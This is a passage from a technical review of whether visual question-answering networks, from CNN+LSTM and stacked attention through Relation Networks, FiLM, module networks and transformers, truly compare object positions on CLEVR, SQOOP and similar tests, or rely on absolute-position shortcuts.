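None of these tests penalizes a model for storing absolute positions. A model that stores *x* = 0.2 and *y* = 0.4 can find the right answer by subtracting one from the other. CLEVR defines "left of" in much the same way. The half-image rule also uses absolute position, but it is weak because it leaves out *y*.

Finding position information inside a network therefore does not show how the network answers. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou make a related point about What'sUp. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's internal numbers. The probes could often predict from one image vector whether the small object was to the left or right of the furniture. Because the furniture stays in the centre, a probe needs only the small object's position. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou conclude that the probes'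 success is not evidence that the vector links two objects to their places.

To show that a model compares two positions, a test has to show that both affect its answer. Song and colleagues changed the stored locations inside three vision-language models, and their results suggest that these models do compare positions. A simpler test, which doesn't require access to a model's internals, is to move only the reference object. If X stays at 0.3 and Y moves from 0.1 to 0.6, the correct answer changes from "right" to "left". The half-image rule gives "left" both times because it uses only X's position.

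## Why did CNN and LSTM models have trouble with spatial relations?

To compare two positions, a network must have both and connect each to the right object. The systems tested on CLEVR made this difficult in several ways, which are easiest to see with the question "Is the cube left of the sphere?" CLEVR has no questions in exactly this form, but the closest ones, existence questions such as "Are there any cubes to the right of the red thing?", need the same kind of comparison.

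### How CNN+LSTM loses location

The classifier in CNN+LSTM receives the question vector and a single image vector, which is the average of the 49 vectors in a 7 by 7 grid.

Suppose one cell shows the cube and has the vector *c*, another shows the sphere and has the vector *s*, and the rest show only the ground. If the cube and the sphere swap places, their vectors swap cells, but the sum is still *c* + *s*. The classifier therefore gets the same input, even though the correct answer has reversed.

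Adding location to the vectors does not necessarily help. Let *c* and *s* be the vectors for the cube and the sphere, and let *l* and *r* be the numbers that cells on the left and right add to their vectors. With the cube on the left, the sum is (*c* + *l*) + (*s* + *r*). With the cube on the right, it is (*c* + *r*) + (*s* + *l*), which is the same, so the average is the same too. A model can tell from the average that there is something on each side, but not which object is where. To preserve that information, a feature has to combine content and place, for example by being high only for a cube on the left, or cover both objects, for example by being high for a cube with a sphere to its right.

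Some information about location survives averaging. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, put a small photograph in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a CNN to name the cell from averaged features. It was always right, even on a 7 by 7 grid. A version that shuffled the averaged numbers before classifying them scored only 21% on that grid, so particular numbers must have represented particular places. The researchers could also read the location from a ResNet-18 trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. But each image contained a single object, for which the added numbers *l* or *r* are enough, so the experiment does not show that an average can preserve the locations of two objects.

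CNN+LSTM also computes the image vector without using the question. For an image with ten objects, the vector would have to hold the left-right and front-back order of all 45 pairs, in case a question asks about one of them. The CNN's training on ImageNet did not encourage this, because it rewarded only naming what a photograph shows. The system's low score on the colour of single objects suggests that the average often failed to connect colours to objects too.

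### What attention keeps

CNN+LSTM+SA keeps the grid, but Yang and colleagues' formulas do not use a cell's row or column to compute its score. The system can therefore use location only if the CNN has already encoded it in the vectors.

If it has, two rounds of attention could in principle answer the question:

1. The first round puts its weight on the sphere and adds the sphere's vector, including its location, to the question vector.
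2. The second round compares each cell's location with the stored one and favours cells that show a cube further to the left.
3. The classifier checks whether the resulting vector belongs to a cube.

The last step is awkward because the weights always add up to one. If there is no cube to the left of the sphere, the system still has to put the weight somewhere, and the classifier has to detect that the result does not match the question. A question about the cube's colour avoids this problem because CLEVR guarantees that the cube exists. This may be one reason the system did much better on attribute queries than on existence questions.

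If a round of attention divides its weight equally between the cube and the sphere, it adds ½*c* + ½*s* to the question. This loses their order, just as averaging does. Concentrating on one object at a time avoids the mixture. This fits Johnson and colleagues' suspicion that the attention could not cover two objects at once, although a stronger classifier later eased the problem.

The half-image rule needs only one round that favours cubes in the left half of the image, and it doesn't use the sphere. If the CNN's features contain location, this design makes the shortcut easier to learn than the comparison.

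### How a CNN can encode location

A CNN applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so when an object moves, a filter's response moves with it and otherwise stays the same. The features would therefore contain no information about location if not for the image's border. A filter three cells wide, centred on the outermost cell, extends one cell beyond the image, and most CNNs fill the missing cell with a zero, which is called *zero padding*.

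The table shows its effect on a row of eight identical cells. Each layer replaces a cell with the sum of itself and its two neighbours.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one layer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After two layers | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| After three layers | 13 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 27 | 26 | 22 | 13 |

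The border's effect spreads inwards one cell per layer, until each cell's value depends on its distance from the edge. A filter that adds only the left neighbour would produce different values at the left and right edges.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for absolute position information in networks trained on ImageNet. They left the networks unchanged and trained one small layer to turn their features into a map that changes steadily from left to right, whatever the image shows. On photographs, the rank correlation between the predicted and correct maps was 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, where 1 is a perfect ordering. When the small layer received the photographs directly, the correlation was 0.01. ResNet-152 reached 0.99 on plain black images, so the layer did not depend on what the pictures showed.

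Removing the padding from VGG-16 lowered its correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. The drop may overstate the role of padding, because the network had learned its filters with padding. In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues concluded that a lack of padding "precludes position encoding".

In contrast, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) found in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* that their unpadded network relied on location the most. The results probably differ because Islam and his co-authors tested whether networks could give the location of every point, while Kayhan and van Gemert needed only the location of an object. Without padding, a filter passes over the outermost pixels fewer times than over the rest, so the response to an object can depend on how close it is to the edge. On a blank image, an unpadded network gives the same output everywhere,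 so the output contains no information about location.

Kayhan and van Gemert also found that the image border affects features far from it. A ResNet-18 could still classify whether a picture was at the top left or bottom right of a black square after another 128 pixels of black were added around the square. In a standard 224-pixel image, no point is more than 112 pixels from the border. None of these studies tested ResNet-101, the CNN used on CLEVR, but it belongs to the same family as ResNet-18, and its features very probably contained location information too.

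In another of their experiments, a network had to judge whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, the pair was always near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when green was on the left. A small CNN with ordinary zero padding scored 99.8% on new images with this pattern but 8.4% when the researchers reversed it, because the network had learned how high the blocks were in the image instead of their order. With enough extra padding for every part of each filter to pass over every pixel, the same design could not use location, and it scored 89.7% on both tests.

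A CNN that could learn "left of" did not learn it when absolute position gave the answer. That shortcut was more reliable than the one in CLEVR, though, because height predicted the answer perfectly during training. The half-image rule fails on some CLEVR questions, so a network can still reduce its training error by learning more than that rule.

### Location that is hard to read

The location information that CNNs get from the image borders may not be in a form that is easy to use. In *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*, Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018) trained CNNs to give the coordinates of one white pixel on a black canvas of 64 by 64 pixels. When the test positions were scattered among the training positions, a network with 85,000 parameters was less than half a pixel off on average. When the researchers kept a quarter of the canvas for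 testing, the same network failed completely. A smaller network was about five pixels off in the unseen quarter, but did poorly on the scattered positions.

CNNs also had difficulty with the reverse task, marking the pixel at given coordinates. After more than an hour of training, the best CNN correctly marked 86% of test positions scattered across the image. The CNNs got almost none right when the test positions were all in a quarter of the image left out of training.

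The researchers' remedy, CoordConv, gives a layer two extra input grids, one holding each cell's row and the other its column. A 7,500-parameter network with CoordConv learned in 10 to 20 seconds to mark every pixel correctly, and a 900-parameter one learned to read coordinates in both tests. Several later CLEVR networks used similar coordinates.

A model that had memorised a table of positions would be expected to fail in an unseen region. Imprecise locations also cause more errors when comparing two objects' positions than when applying the half-image rule, which only requires knowing which side of the image one object is on.

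### Spatial relations that CNNs learned easily

This doesn't mean that spatial relations are difficult for CNNs in general. In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine CNNs on each of 23 problems from an earlier test. Each problem required a network to sort line drawings into two classes according to a hidden rule, and had a million training images. The CNNs learned many of the rules about position well, such as whether the largest of three shapes is between the other two. They did consistently worse on rules about sameness, such as whether two shapes are identical, and barely beat chance on some of them.

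The drawings differed from problem to problem, so the researchers also made a set of images they could use to test both kinds of rule. Each image showed small square patterns of black and white pixels at random places. For the spatial task, the network had to determine whether the patterns were arranged horizontally or vertically. For the sameness task, it had to determine whether at least two of them were identical. The researchers varied the image width from 30 to 180 pixels, the pattern width from 3 to 7 pixels, and the number of patterns from two to six. They trained a CNN ten times at each setting on 20 million images.

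In every run, the CNN learned the spatial task almost immediately and approached 100% accuracy. On the sameness task, more than half of the runs never did better than chance when the image was wider than 60 pixels. Making the patterns larger had no visible effect, even though the number of possible patterns rises from 512 at 3 by 3 pixels to more than 500 trillion at 7 by 7.

Kim and colleagues infer that the CNNs learned a separate filter for each arrangement rather than memorising the patterns. Such a filter could subtract one region of the image from another, so that identical patterns cancel out, but it works only for patterns that are the right distance and direction apart. Two 4-pixel patterns can have about 2,800 displacements in a 30-pixel image and about 125,000 in a 180-pixel image. Kim and colleagues argue that storing a template for every arrangement of objects soon becomes intractable.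 Judging whether two patterns are arranged horizontally takes far fewer filters, because many displacements have the same answer and the patterns' appearance does not matter.

As a check, the researchers gave each pattern its own copy of the image and its own CNN channel, then joined the results. With the objects already separated, this network easily learned both tasks at every setting within 5 million images.

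The paper's results on spatial relations do not support the broader claim in its discussion of a "fundamental inability to efficiently and robustly learn visual relations". They are also less informative about "left of" than they may seem. Two patterns side by side are still side by side after they swap places, so the CNN never had to work out which one was on the left.

### The AlexNet study

Zhang, Wu and Du (2019), in *Challenge of Spatial Cognition for Deep Learning*, tested a relation in which the order of the two shapes matters. They trained AlexNet, an early CNN for photographs, to judge whether the brighter shape was to the left or right of the darker one. With only 2,400 training images, it scored 100% on new images of the same kind. The shapes were placed randomly, so the network could not have reached that score from the position of one shape and must have used both.

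It also did well on shapes that were larger or smaller than any in training (100% and 96.1%) and on irregular and non-convex shapes (99.5% and 100%). Other spatial concepts transferred less well. The networks were almost perfect on every task in the table when tested on images like those in training.

| Task | AlexNet, sizes outside the training range | Best of four CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Brighter shape left or right | 96.1–100% | only AlexNet tested |
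| Brighter shape in front or behind | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Brighter shape larger or smaller | 84.4% | 86.4% |
| Shape convex or not, three colours | 61.2% | 69.2% |
| Line straight or bent, three colours | 65.8% | 78.4% |

"In front" here means partly covering the other shape, unlike in CLEVR. The study also did not hold out any region of the image from training, so AlexNet could have passed the left-right test with something like a table of positions.

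### Why the same relation was harder in CLEVR

In these experiments, the objects to compare were the same in every image, either the brighter and the darker shape or the red and the green block, while in CLEVR they vary by question. The networks also differed.

| Network | Objects to compare | Filters trained on the task | What reaches the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN of Kim and colleagues | any two patterns | yes | the whole grid |
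| AlexNet of Zhang and colleagues | brighter and darker | yes | the whole grid |
| CNN of Kayhan and van Gemert | red and green | yes | the highest value of each feature |
| CNN+LSTM on CLEVR | named in each question | no | average of the grid |
| CNN+LSTM+SA on CLEVR | named in each question | no | weighted sum of the grid |

A classifier that receives the whole grid can learn separate weights for each place, so it keeps location information. Kayhan and van Gemert's network discarded the grid but could still learn the order of the blocks, because training could shape a filter that covers both blocks and responds to "red, then green". In the CLEVR systems, the classifier did not receive the whole grid, and training could not shape such a filter.

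A filter for each arrangement would not have worked in CLEVR anyway, because there are about 350 million combinations. Two objects can occupy the cells of a 14 by 14 grid in 38,220 ways, and each object can have 96 appearances. A system that first finds the two objects needs only their columns, which form 196 pairs. The hard part is therefore using the words of a question to find two separate locations. Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2020) similarly object in *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* that visual question answering mixes the learning of relations with problems of language.

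There is some direct evidence that finding the objects is demanding for a network even without language. Vaishnav, Cadene and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Computational Demands Underlying Visual Reasoning*, trained ResNets on the 23 problems that Kim and colleagues had used. With 500 examples, an 18-layer network was enough for simple relations, such as whether shapes touch or one is inside another. Problems that first required picking out shapes by size, such as whether two small shapes are equally far from a large one, needed up to 152 layers. Adding spatial attention to a 50-layer network clearly improved its accuracy on these problems, but made little difference on the simple relations, which it already handled well.

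## Did later networks that solved CLEVR learn the relations?

Within a year of CLEVR's release, two new kinds of network outscored people on it. People scored 92.6%, Relation Networks 95.5% and FiLM 97.7%. The half-image rule alone could not produce such scores, but neither network's creators tested how their network judged spatial relations. Later experiments on simpler pictures showed which parts of the designs helped. They also showed that a network can handle familiar pairs of objects almost perfectly but fail when a question combines two familiar objects for the first time.

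### Relation Networks

Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, built a network that looks at the cells of the image grid two at a time. A small CNN produces the grid, and the network tags each cell's vector with the cell's coordinates. One function, *g*, processes every pair of cells together with the question vector *q*. A second function, *f*, turns the sum of the results into an answer:

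answer = *f*( Σ<sub>i,j</sub> *g*(*o*<sub>i</sub>, *o*<sub>j</sub>, *q*) )

Here *o*<sub>i</sub> is the vector for cell *i*, including its coordinates. Both functions are small trained networks. On CLEVR, the CNN halves the width and height of a 128 by 128 pixel image four times, which leaves 8 by 8 cells and 4,096 ordered pairs.

For "Is the cube left of the sphere?", *g* could return 1 if the first cell shows a cube, the second shows a sphere and the first has the smaller *x*, and 0 otherwise. The answer is "yes" if the sum over all pairs is above zero. Summing over pairs keeps the order of the two objects, which summing over single cells would lose. Because *g* is the same for all pairs, what it learns from objects in two places can carry over to other places.

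The design accounts for only part of the improvement. When Santoro and his co-authors retrained CNN+LSTM+SA with better settings and also trained its CNN on CLEVR, its score rose from 68.5% to 76.6%.

They also made a simpler test, Sort-of-CLEVR, with six flat squares or circles per image, each in a different colour. Some of its questions ask whether an object is in the left or right half of the image, which is what the half-image rule checks. Others ask for the shape of the object closest to, or furthest from, a given one. A Relation Network scored above 94% on questions about single objects and on questions about relations. A CNN with an ordinary classifier matched it on single objects but scored only 63% on relations, and 52.3% on questions about the closest and furthest objects, where guessing gives about 50%.

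The network seems to have learned absolute position but not relations. Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026) found a much weaker contrast when they trained a network of the same type in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*. It scored 76% on questions about the left or right half, 67% on the closest object and 74% on the furthest.

Santoro and colleagues suspected that their network failed on CLEVR mainly when objects were largely hidden or a question required precise positions. Of the twelve wrong answers they print, eleven are to questions with a spatial relation, and all nine wrong counts are off by one. A network that locates objects roughly and misjudges a borderline one would make such errors, but we can't tell from twelve selected examples how common they are.

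### FiLM

Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, used the question to change how a CNN processes the image. A *feature map* holds the value of one feature in every cell of the grid. From the question, the network computes two numbers for each map, a scale γ and a shift β, and applies them to the whole map:

FiLM(*F*<sub>c</sub>) = γ<sub>c</sub> *F*<sub>c</sub> + β<sub>c</sub>

If map *c* responds to cylinders and the question is about a sphere, a γ of zero switches the map off. A large γ strengthens a map relevant to the question, and a negative γ reverses the sign of its values. The network does this in four successive blocks, each with its own scales and shifts for 128 maps. The blocks also contain convolutions, which pass information between neighbouring cells. The classifier then receives each feature's highest value across the grid.

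The same γ and β apply in every cell, so the network cannot use the question to focus on the left side of the image unless some map already encodes location. Perez and his co-authors therefore added each cell's coordinates as two extra maps, as CoordConv later did, before every block and before the classifier.

The coordinates were almost unnecessary on CLEVR. A version without them, in which every convolution processed each cell separately, still scored 95.3%. It used fixed features from ResNet-101, the same CNN that had supplied features to CNN+LSTM+SA. Those features must therefore have contained a good deal of usable information about location, but CNN+LSTM+SA lacked a way to use it.

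Perez and colleagues conclude that a single cell's features contain enough spatial information to reason about space. That is plausible, since a cell's features in a deep CNN depend on a wide area of the image around it. But the final classifier receives each feature's highest value across all cells, so it may also have done some of the comparing.

### What the scores show without the filter

Neither paper applies the filter that Johnson and colleagues used to remove questions a network could answer from absolute position. Neither reports separate scores for questions with spatial relations, but the overall scores are high enough to set some limits.

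FiLM answered 99.1% of attribute queries correctly. Even if the filter kept only a tenth of these queries and all of FiLM's errors were among them, FiLM would have answered 91% of the kept queries correctly. Under the same assumptions, the Relation Network, which scored 97.9% on attribute queries, would have answered 79% correctly.

Existence questions set a tighter limit, because a network that strictly followed the half-image rule would wrongly answer every one that the filter keeps. FiLM scored 99.1% on existence questions, so it could have strictly followed the rule only if the filter kept less than 1% of them. That is very unlikely, because the rule misjudges a quarter of randomly placed pairs of objects.

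A memorised table of positions is harder to rule out. CLEVR's test images come from the same generator as its training images, so they contain no new region or arrangement that the table would lack. A table with 14 columns would score 96.4% on randomly placed pairs, and CLEVR's margin between objects removes some of the close pairs that the table would get wrong.

### Why the question has to come early

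*The Visual QA Devil in the Details* (Malinowski and Doersch, 2018) found that a much simpler network could also reach 95.5% accuracy. It copies the question vector into every cell of a 16 by 16 grid, processes each cell separately and adds up the results, without using attention or comparing pairs of cells. Adding the question only after this sum reduced accuracy to 58.0%. The same change reduced a Relation Network's accuracy from 98.8% to 57.2%, so considering every pair did not help when the question was added only afterwards. A standard step that rescales features during training made a difference of only one or two points.

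The cube and sphere example shows why early fusion can work without pairs. If each cell receives the question, the cell that shows the cube can encode the cube's horizontal position in one number, and the cell that shows the sphere can encode the sphere's position in another. If the cube is at 0.3 and the sphere is at 0.7, the sum keeps the two values separate, and the classifier only has to compare them. Without the question, the network would need separate numbers for every object that a question might be about.

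### Which parts helped with spatial relations

CLEVR mixes spatial relations with counting, colours and much else. Kuhnle and Copestake therefore compared the designs on spatial statements alone. Their images measured 64 by 64 pixels and showed four to ten flat, coloured shapes at random places on black. There were three types of statement to judge as true or false:

- explicit, such as "X is to the left of Y"
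- comparative, such as "The lower cross is green"
- superlative, such as "The leftmost circle is gray"

For each type, the researchers generated 500,000 training examples and trained every network three times. All networks used the same small CNN, so that differences in their results would come from how they combined the image with the question. "MC" in the table is the simple network of Malinowski and Doersch.

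| Network | Coordinates in its design | Explicit | Comparative | Superlative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | yes | about 77% | about 97% | about 97% |
| Relation Network | yes | 74% | about 97% | about 97% |
| MC | no | at most 5 points above CNN+LSTM | about 78% | 85% |
| Stacked attention | no | at most 5 points above CNN+LSTM | no clear gain over CNN+LSTM | slightly above CNN+LSTM |

All four networks had published CLEVR scores. FiLM, the Relation Network and MC scored within about two points of each other on CLEVR but differed by up to 19 points on these statements.

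No network reached 80% on the explicit statements. The researchers attribute this mainly to statements that mention two different shapes, since FiLM did far better when colour alone identified the objects. "Left", "right", "above" and "below" were also easier than relations such as "closer to the triangle than". The networks therefore seem to have had more trouble finding two objects from their descriptions than judging which was further left.

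#### Adding and removing coordinates

FiLM and the Relation Network were the only two networks with coordinates, so Kuhnle and Copestake removed the coordinates from those two and added them to the others. MC and the Relation Network performed about equally well with coordinates and about equally badly without them. The main difference between the two designs is that the Relation Network processes cells in pairs, its central idea, while MC processes them one at a time, so using pairs made little difference here.

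Stacked attention with coordinates came close to the others on superlatives and reached about 91% on comparatives, but did not improve on explicit statements. CNN+LSTM gained almost 10 points on superlatives, even though it averages the grid before it uses the question.

The shared CNN helps explain why coordinates mattered so much more here than on CLEVR. It has only three layers, and each cell of its 8 by 8 grid reflects a patch about 15 pixels wide. The zeros around the border can therefore affect only cells at the edge of the grid, and the other cells contain no information about their position. ResNet-101 has many more layers, so the border's effect can spread across the image.

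MC's 78% and 85% are therefore surprisingly high for a network with so little information about location. Some of the false statements were probably easy to reject without knowing where the shapes were. If a scene has a red circle and a blue one, "The left circle is green" is false wherever the circles are. For the same reason, 97% on these statements is weaker evidence than it seems that a network compared the shapes' positions. The researchers did not check how the networks did when both shapes were in the same half of the image.

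The coordinates that helped are absolute positions. Kuhnle and Copestake call them "relative", but they give each cell's place in the image frame, not its distance from another object. So the fix for poor performance on spatial relations was to give the network better absolute positions, from which it could work out the relations.

#### The alternative to coordinates

FiLM did just as well without coordinates. Each of its convolutions covers 3 by 3 cells, so after four blocks a cell near the middle of the grid can combine information from almost the whole grid. This lets the network detect directly that one shape is to the left of another. The other networks cannot do this because they process each cell or pair of cells separately.

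Convolutions improved MC, which attaches the question vector to each cell, only when MC also scaled its features as FiLM does. With both changes, MC performed almost as well as FiLM, and so did CNN+LSTM once it received the question early. As Perez and colleagues point out, attaching a vector to each cell amounts to shifting the features by a fixed amount. FiLM can also switch features off or reverse them. This mattered less on CLEVR, where a FiLM network that could only shift its features scored 95.9%.

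Kuhnle and Copestake could not try the same changes on the Relation Network because that network splits the grid into pairs of cells, which destroys the two-dimensional arrangement that convolutions need.

#### Easy examples as lessons

The other examples in a network's training also affect what it learns. Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake (2018), in *How clever is the FiLM model, and how clever can it be?*, trained FiLM only on statements about relations, in images with up to 14 shapes. It scored 50.6%, no better than guessing, and did as badly when they limited the statements to spatial relations. FiLM did better in the 2019 study, perhaps because it was trained for twice as long and on less crowded images.

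With only two shapes per image, FiLM's accuracy stayed near 75% for about 50,000 training steps and then climbed to 85%. The half-image rule would score 75% on two randomly placed objects, so FiLM may have learned that rule first. The match could also be a coincidence, because some false statements may have been wrong for reasons other than position.

After further training on the harder statements, this network reached about 95%. Mixing easy and hard statements from the start sometimes worked as well, but FiLM stayed at chance when 45% or 60% of the statements were easy. CLEVR's many simple questions may have helped networks learn its spatial ones in a similar way. A high score on CLEVR does not guarantee that the same design will learn spatial relations from other data.

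### New pairs of familiar objects

A network that compares positions should be able to do so for any objects. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues tested this in *Systematic Generalization* (2018) with SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs). Each 64-by-64-pixel image shows five letters or digits at random positions, and each question has the form "Is there an A left of a B?" With 36 characters and four relations (left of, right of, above and below), there are 5,040 possible questions.

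In training, each character appears as the subject with only *k* different reference objects, called its *partners*. The test uses all the other pairs. If each character has one partner, the network might train on questions about A and B and about C and D, then be tested on A and D. Every training set has a million examples, so changing *k* changes the variety of pairs but not the amount of data.

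The researchers also made "no" answers hard to guess. Both characters in the question are always in the image. If the answer to "Is X left of Y?" is "no", the image also contains another character that X is left of, and another that is left of Y. A network therefore cannot answer just by checking whether X has something to its right.

#### Three ways to connect the same modules

The study compared general designs such as FiLM with *neural module networks*, which build a network out of small components for each question. Each had three modules, one for each object and one for the relation. The researchers connected them in three ways:

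- In a *tree*, the two object modules each receive the image, and the relation module receives both their outputs.
- In a *chain*, the first object module receives the image and passes its output to the second, which passes its own to the relation module.
- In a *chain with shortcuts*, the order is the same, but every module also receives the image.

The table gives accuracy on new pairs, except in the last column, where all pairs appear in training and only the images are new. Guessing scores 50%. MAC is a general network that repeatedly attends to words in the question and then to parts of the image.

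| Network | 1 partner | 2 partners | 18 partners | All 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules in a tree | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | – |
| MAC | 86.3% | 90.8% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| Tree that learns which words each module uses | 72.8% | 97.2% | 99.8% | – |
| FiLM | 65.3% | higher | up to 2% errors in some runs | over 99% |
| Modules in a chain | barely above 50% | poor | poor | learned the task |
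| CNN+LSTM, Relation Network | failed | failed | failed | failed |

The chain with shortcuts did about as well as the general networks. Only the tree generalised from one partner every time. The tree has the same modules as the chain, so the difference must come from the connections. In a tree, each object module can find its own character independently of the other, and the relation module can then compare the two places without information about what is there. In a chain, the second module receives the image only through the first, and can learn to depend on which character came before.

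MAC's error rate varied widely around its average from run to run. In 3 of 15 runs with one partner, it was only about 0.5%. In those runs, one of MAC's steps concentrated on the word for X and another on the word for Y, so MAC had learned the separation that the researchers had built into the tree.

However, learning such a structure was unreliable. One version learned during training whether to use the tree or the chain. When it started with a 90% probability of using the tree, it kept the tree and had an error rate under 1% with one partner. When it started at 10%, it settled on the chain and had an error rate of 32% or 48%, depending on the type of module.

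#### Two later studies

D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, found that the tree has a limit too. With five characters per image and one partner, two versions of it scored 99.8% and 99.96% on new pairs. When the training images contained only the two characters in the question, accuracy fell to 84% for a version that shares one module among all words and 88.5% for one with separate weights for each word. In these images a character always appears with the same companion, so a module that should find only one of them can learn to use the other as well, even when the modules are connected correctly.

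Willems and colleagues (2026) used SQOOP to test a different design, SyncNet. Each of its modules receives part of the image and exchanges messages with the others. A changing internal signal called a phase controls which messages reach which module. They compared SyncNet with six networks, including FiLM, a Relation Network and a small transformer.

| | 1 partner | 2 partners | 4 partners |
|---|---|---|---|
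| SyncNet, new pairs | 72.9% | 81.1% | 96.3% |
| Next best network, new pairs | 67.8% | 77.2% | 90.4% |

With eight or more partners, SyncNet, FiLM, the transformer and one other network did about equally well. The phases do not seem to explain SyncNet's lead, because a version whose modules select messages by content scored 72.5% with one partner. The study did not include a hand-connected tree, which remains far better on this test.

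The comparison also corrects part of the 2018 result. The Relation Network and CNN+LSTM again failed to train with the common settings, but both learned the training pairs almost perfectly with larger batches of examples and some other changes. Their complete failure on SQOOP was therefore a training problem and does not prove that the designs cannot represent "left of".

### Is failure on new pairs the same fault?

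The half-image rule uses only the subject's location, so it should do equally well on familiar and new pairs. If the characters are spread evenly, we can calculate its accuracy on SQOOP from how the images are made. When "X is left of Y" is true, X is the leftmost of two randomly placed characters, so it is in the left half 75% of the time. When the statement is false, the two additional characters force the order X′, Y, X, Y′ from left to right. X is then third of four, so it is in the right half 11/16, or 69%, of the time. True and false images are equally common, so the rule scores about 72%. Moving the dividing line could raise this only to 73%.

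| Strategy | Familiar pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Half-image rule | about 72% | about 72% |
| One table of positions for all objects | high | equally high |
| Separate rule for each pair of objects | up to 100% | no rule to apply |
| True comparison | 100% | 100% |

FiLM was almost perfect on familiar pairs, so it was not following the half-image rule there. It scored 65% on new pairs, but those errors reflect a different fault, since its ability to judge "left of" depends on which objects it is comparing. SQOOP also does not test whether a network has memorised a table of positions, because such a table would work for new pairs as long as the network could find both objects.

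Both faults can arise when the training data let a network ignore part of the problem. A network that uses the half-image rule ignores where the reference object is. If each subject has only one partner in training, a network can ignore the word for the reference object, since every question about whether A is left of something is about B. When a test question is about A and D, the network may still look for B, which is usually not in the image.

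General networks with one partner may have fallen back on absolute position, since their scores, mostly between 65% and 73%, are close to what the half-image rule would give. The chain of modules probably did not fall back on absolute position. Its five runs hardly agreed with each other on new pairs, while five networks using the half-image rule would have given mostly the same answers.

Networks that do well on CLEVR also fail on other new combinations, including some that don't involve location. In the CLEVR paper's test with swapped colours for cubes and cylinders, FiLM's accuracy dropped from 98.3% to 75.6%. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) kept CLEVR's images and recombined familiar phrases into new kinds of question. FiLM scored between 34% and 66% on six of its seven tests. One of these tests asked whether anything was behind a cube identified only as being the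 same colour as the ball. Yet every network in the study scored above 98% on existence questions that nest one spatial relation in another, because CLEVR's training set contains questions of that form.

A high CLEVR score therefore shows that a network can use the positions of both objects in the kinds of scene and question it has trained on, but not that it has one procedure for "left of" that works for any two objects in any two places. SQOOP tests whether networks generalize across objects, but not across places. To find out what networks do on its new pairs, researchers would need to separately score the images that have both characters in the same half of the image.

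## Do transformers trained on simple scenes learn relative position?

No one appears to have applied Johnson and colleagues' absolute-position filter to a transformer trained on CLEVR. Such transformers answer almost every question correctly, and at least one scores too high to be following the half-image rule, but a memorised table of positions could still explain the results. The clearest evidence comes from much smaller transformers trained on ten-pixel images, because researchers could trace how these networks turn two absolute positions into a left-right order.

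### Transformers on CLEVR

Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, compared several transformers on CLEVR and on CLOSURE, which recombines CLEVR's phrases into new kinds of question.

| Network | CLEVR | CLOSURE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 97.4% | 57.4% |
| Standard transformer given the functional program | 97.1% | 64.5% |
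| Transformer modules in a chain | 98.0% | 90.9% |
| Transformer modules in a tree | 97.9% | 95.4% |
| MDETR | 99.7% | 53.3% |

The standard transformer used image features from a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, the same kind that CNN+LSTM+SA used when it scored 68.5%. The two module networks have a separate transformer layer for each of CLEVR's 26 elementary steps, so a given step uses the same layer in every question. They connect these layers in the order of the functional program. When the researchers instead assigned layers by each step's place in the chain, accuracy on CLOSURE fell from 90.9% to 68.4%. This fits the SQOOP result that separate modules help a network with new combinations. But CLOSURE uses ordinary CLEVR images, so it doesn't show how the "relate" layer handles positions.

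MDETR (Kamath, Singh and colleagues, 2021) is a transformer that draws boxes around the objects a text mentions. It had more help in its CLEVR training than the 2016 systems did, because it learned to find every object mentioned in a question before it learned to answer questions. For "What is the color of the cube in front of the small cylinder?", the training data marked both the cube and the cylinder, so training directly rewarded finding the reference object (the cylinder), which the half-image rule ignores. A version that skipped this first stage scored only 68.2%. The researchers attribute the low score to that version learning to detect only some of the objects' attributes.

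MDETR answered 99.9% of existence questions and 99.9% of attribute queries correctly, which sets tighter limits than FiLM's scores did. It could have strictly followed the half-image rule only if the filter kept at most about one existence question in a thousand. Under the assumptions used for FiLM, MDETR would have answered about 99% of the kept attribute queries correctly.

MDETR's result on CLEVR-Ref+ is better evidence in one respect, because the network has to pick out the object, not just name its colour. For example, one expression describes the second shiny object from the front, among those to the left of the second metal object from the front. MDETR's top-ranked box was on the correct object for every expression that refers to a single object.

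These results make it very unlikely that MDETR uses the half-image rule. For the standard transformer, Yamada and colleagues' main results give only overall accuracy on CLEVR, so they rule out less. Both models could still be using a table of positions, as could FiLM and the Relation Network.

### How a transformer receives position

A transformer processes a set of vectors called *tokens*, which can represent image patches, words or detected objects. From each token, it computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The attention score of token *i* on token *j* is, up to a constant factor, *q*<sub>i</sub> · *k*<sub>j</sub>. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and token *i* receives the weighted sum of the values:

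Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ij</sub> *v*<sub>j</sub>, where *w*<sub>ij</sub> is proportional to exp(*q*<sub>i</sub> · *k*<sub>j</sub>)

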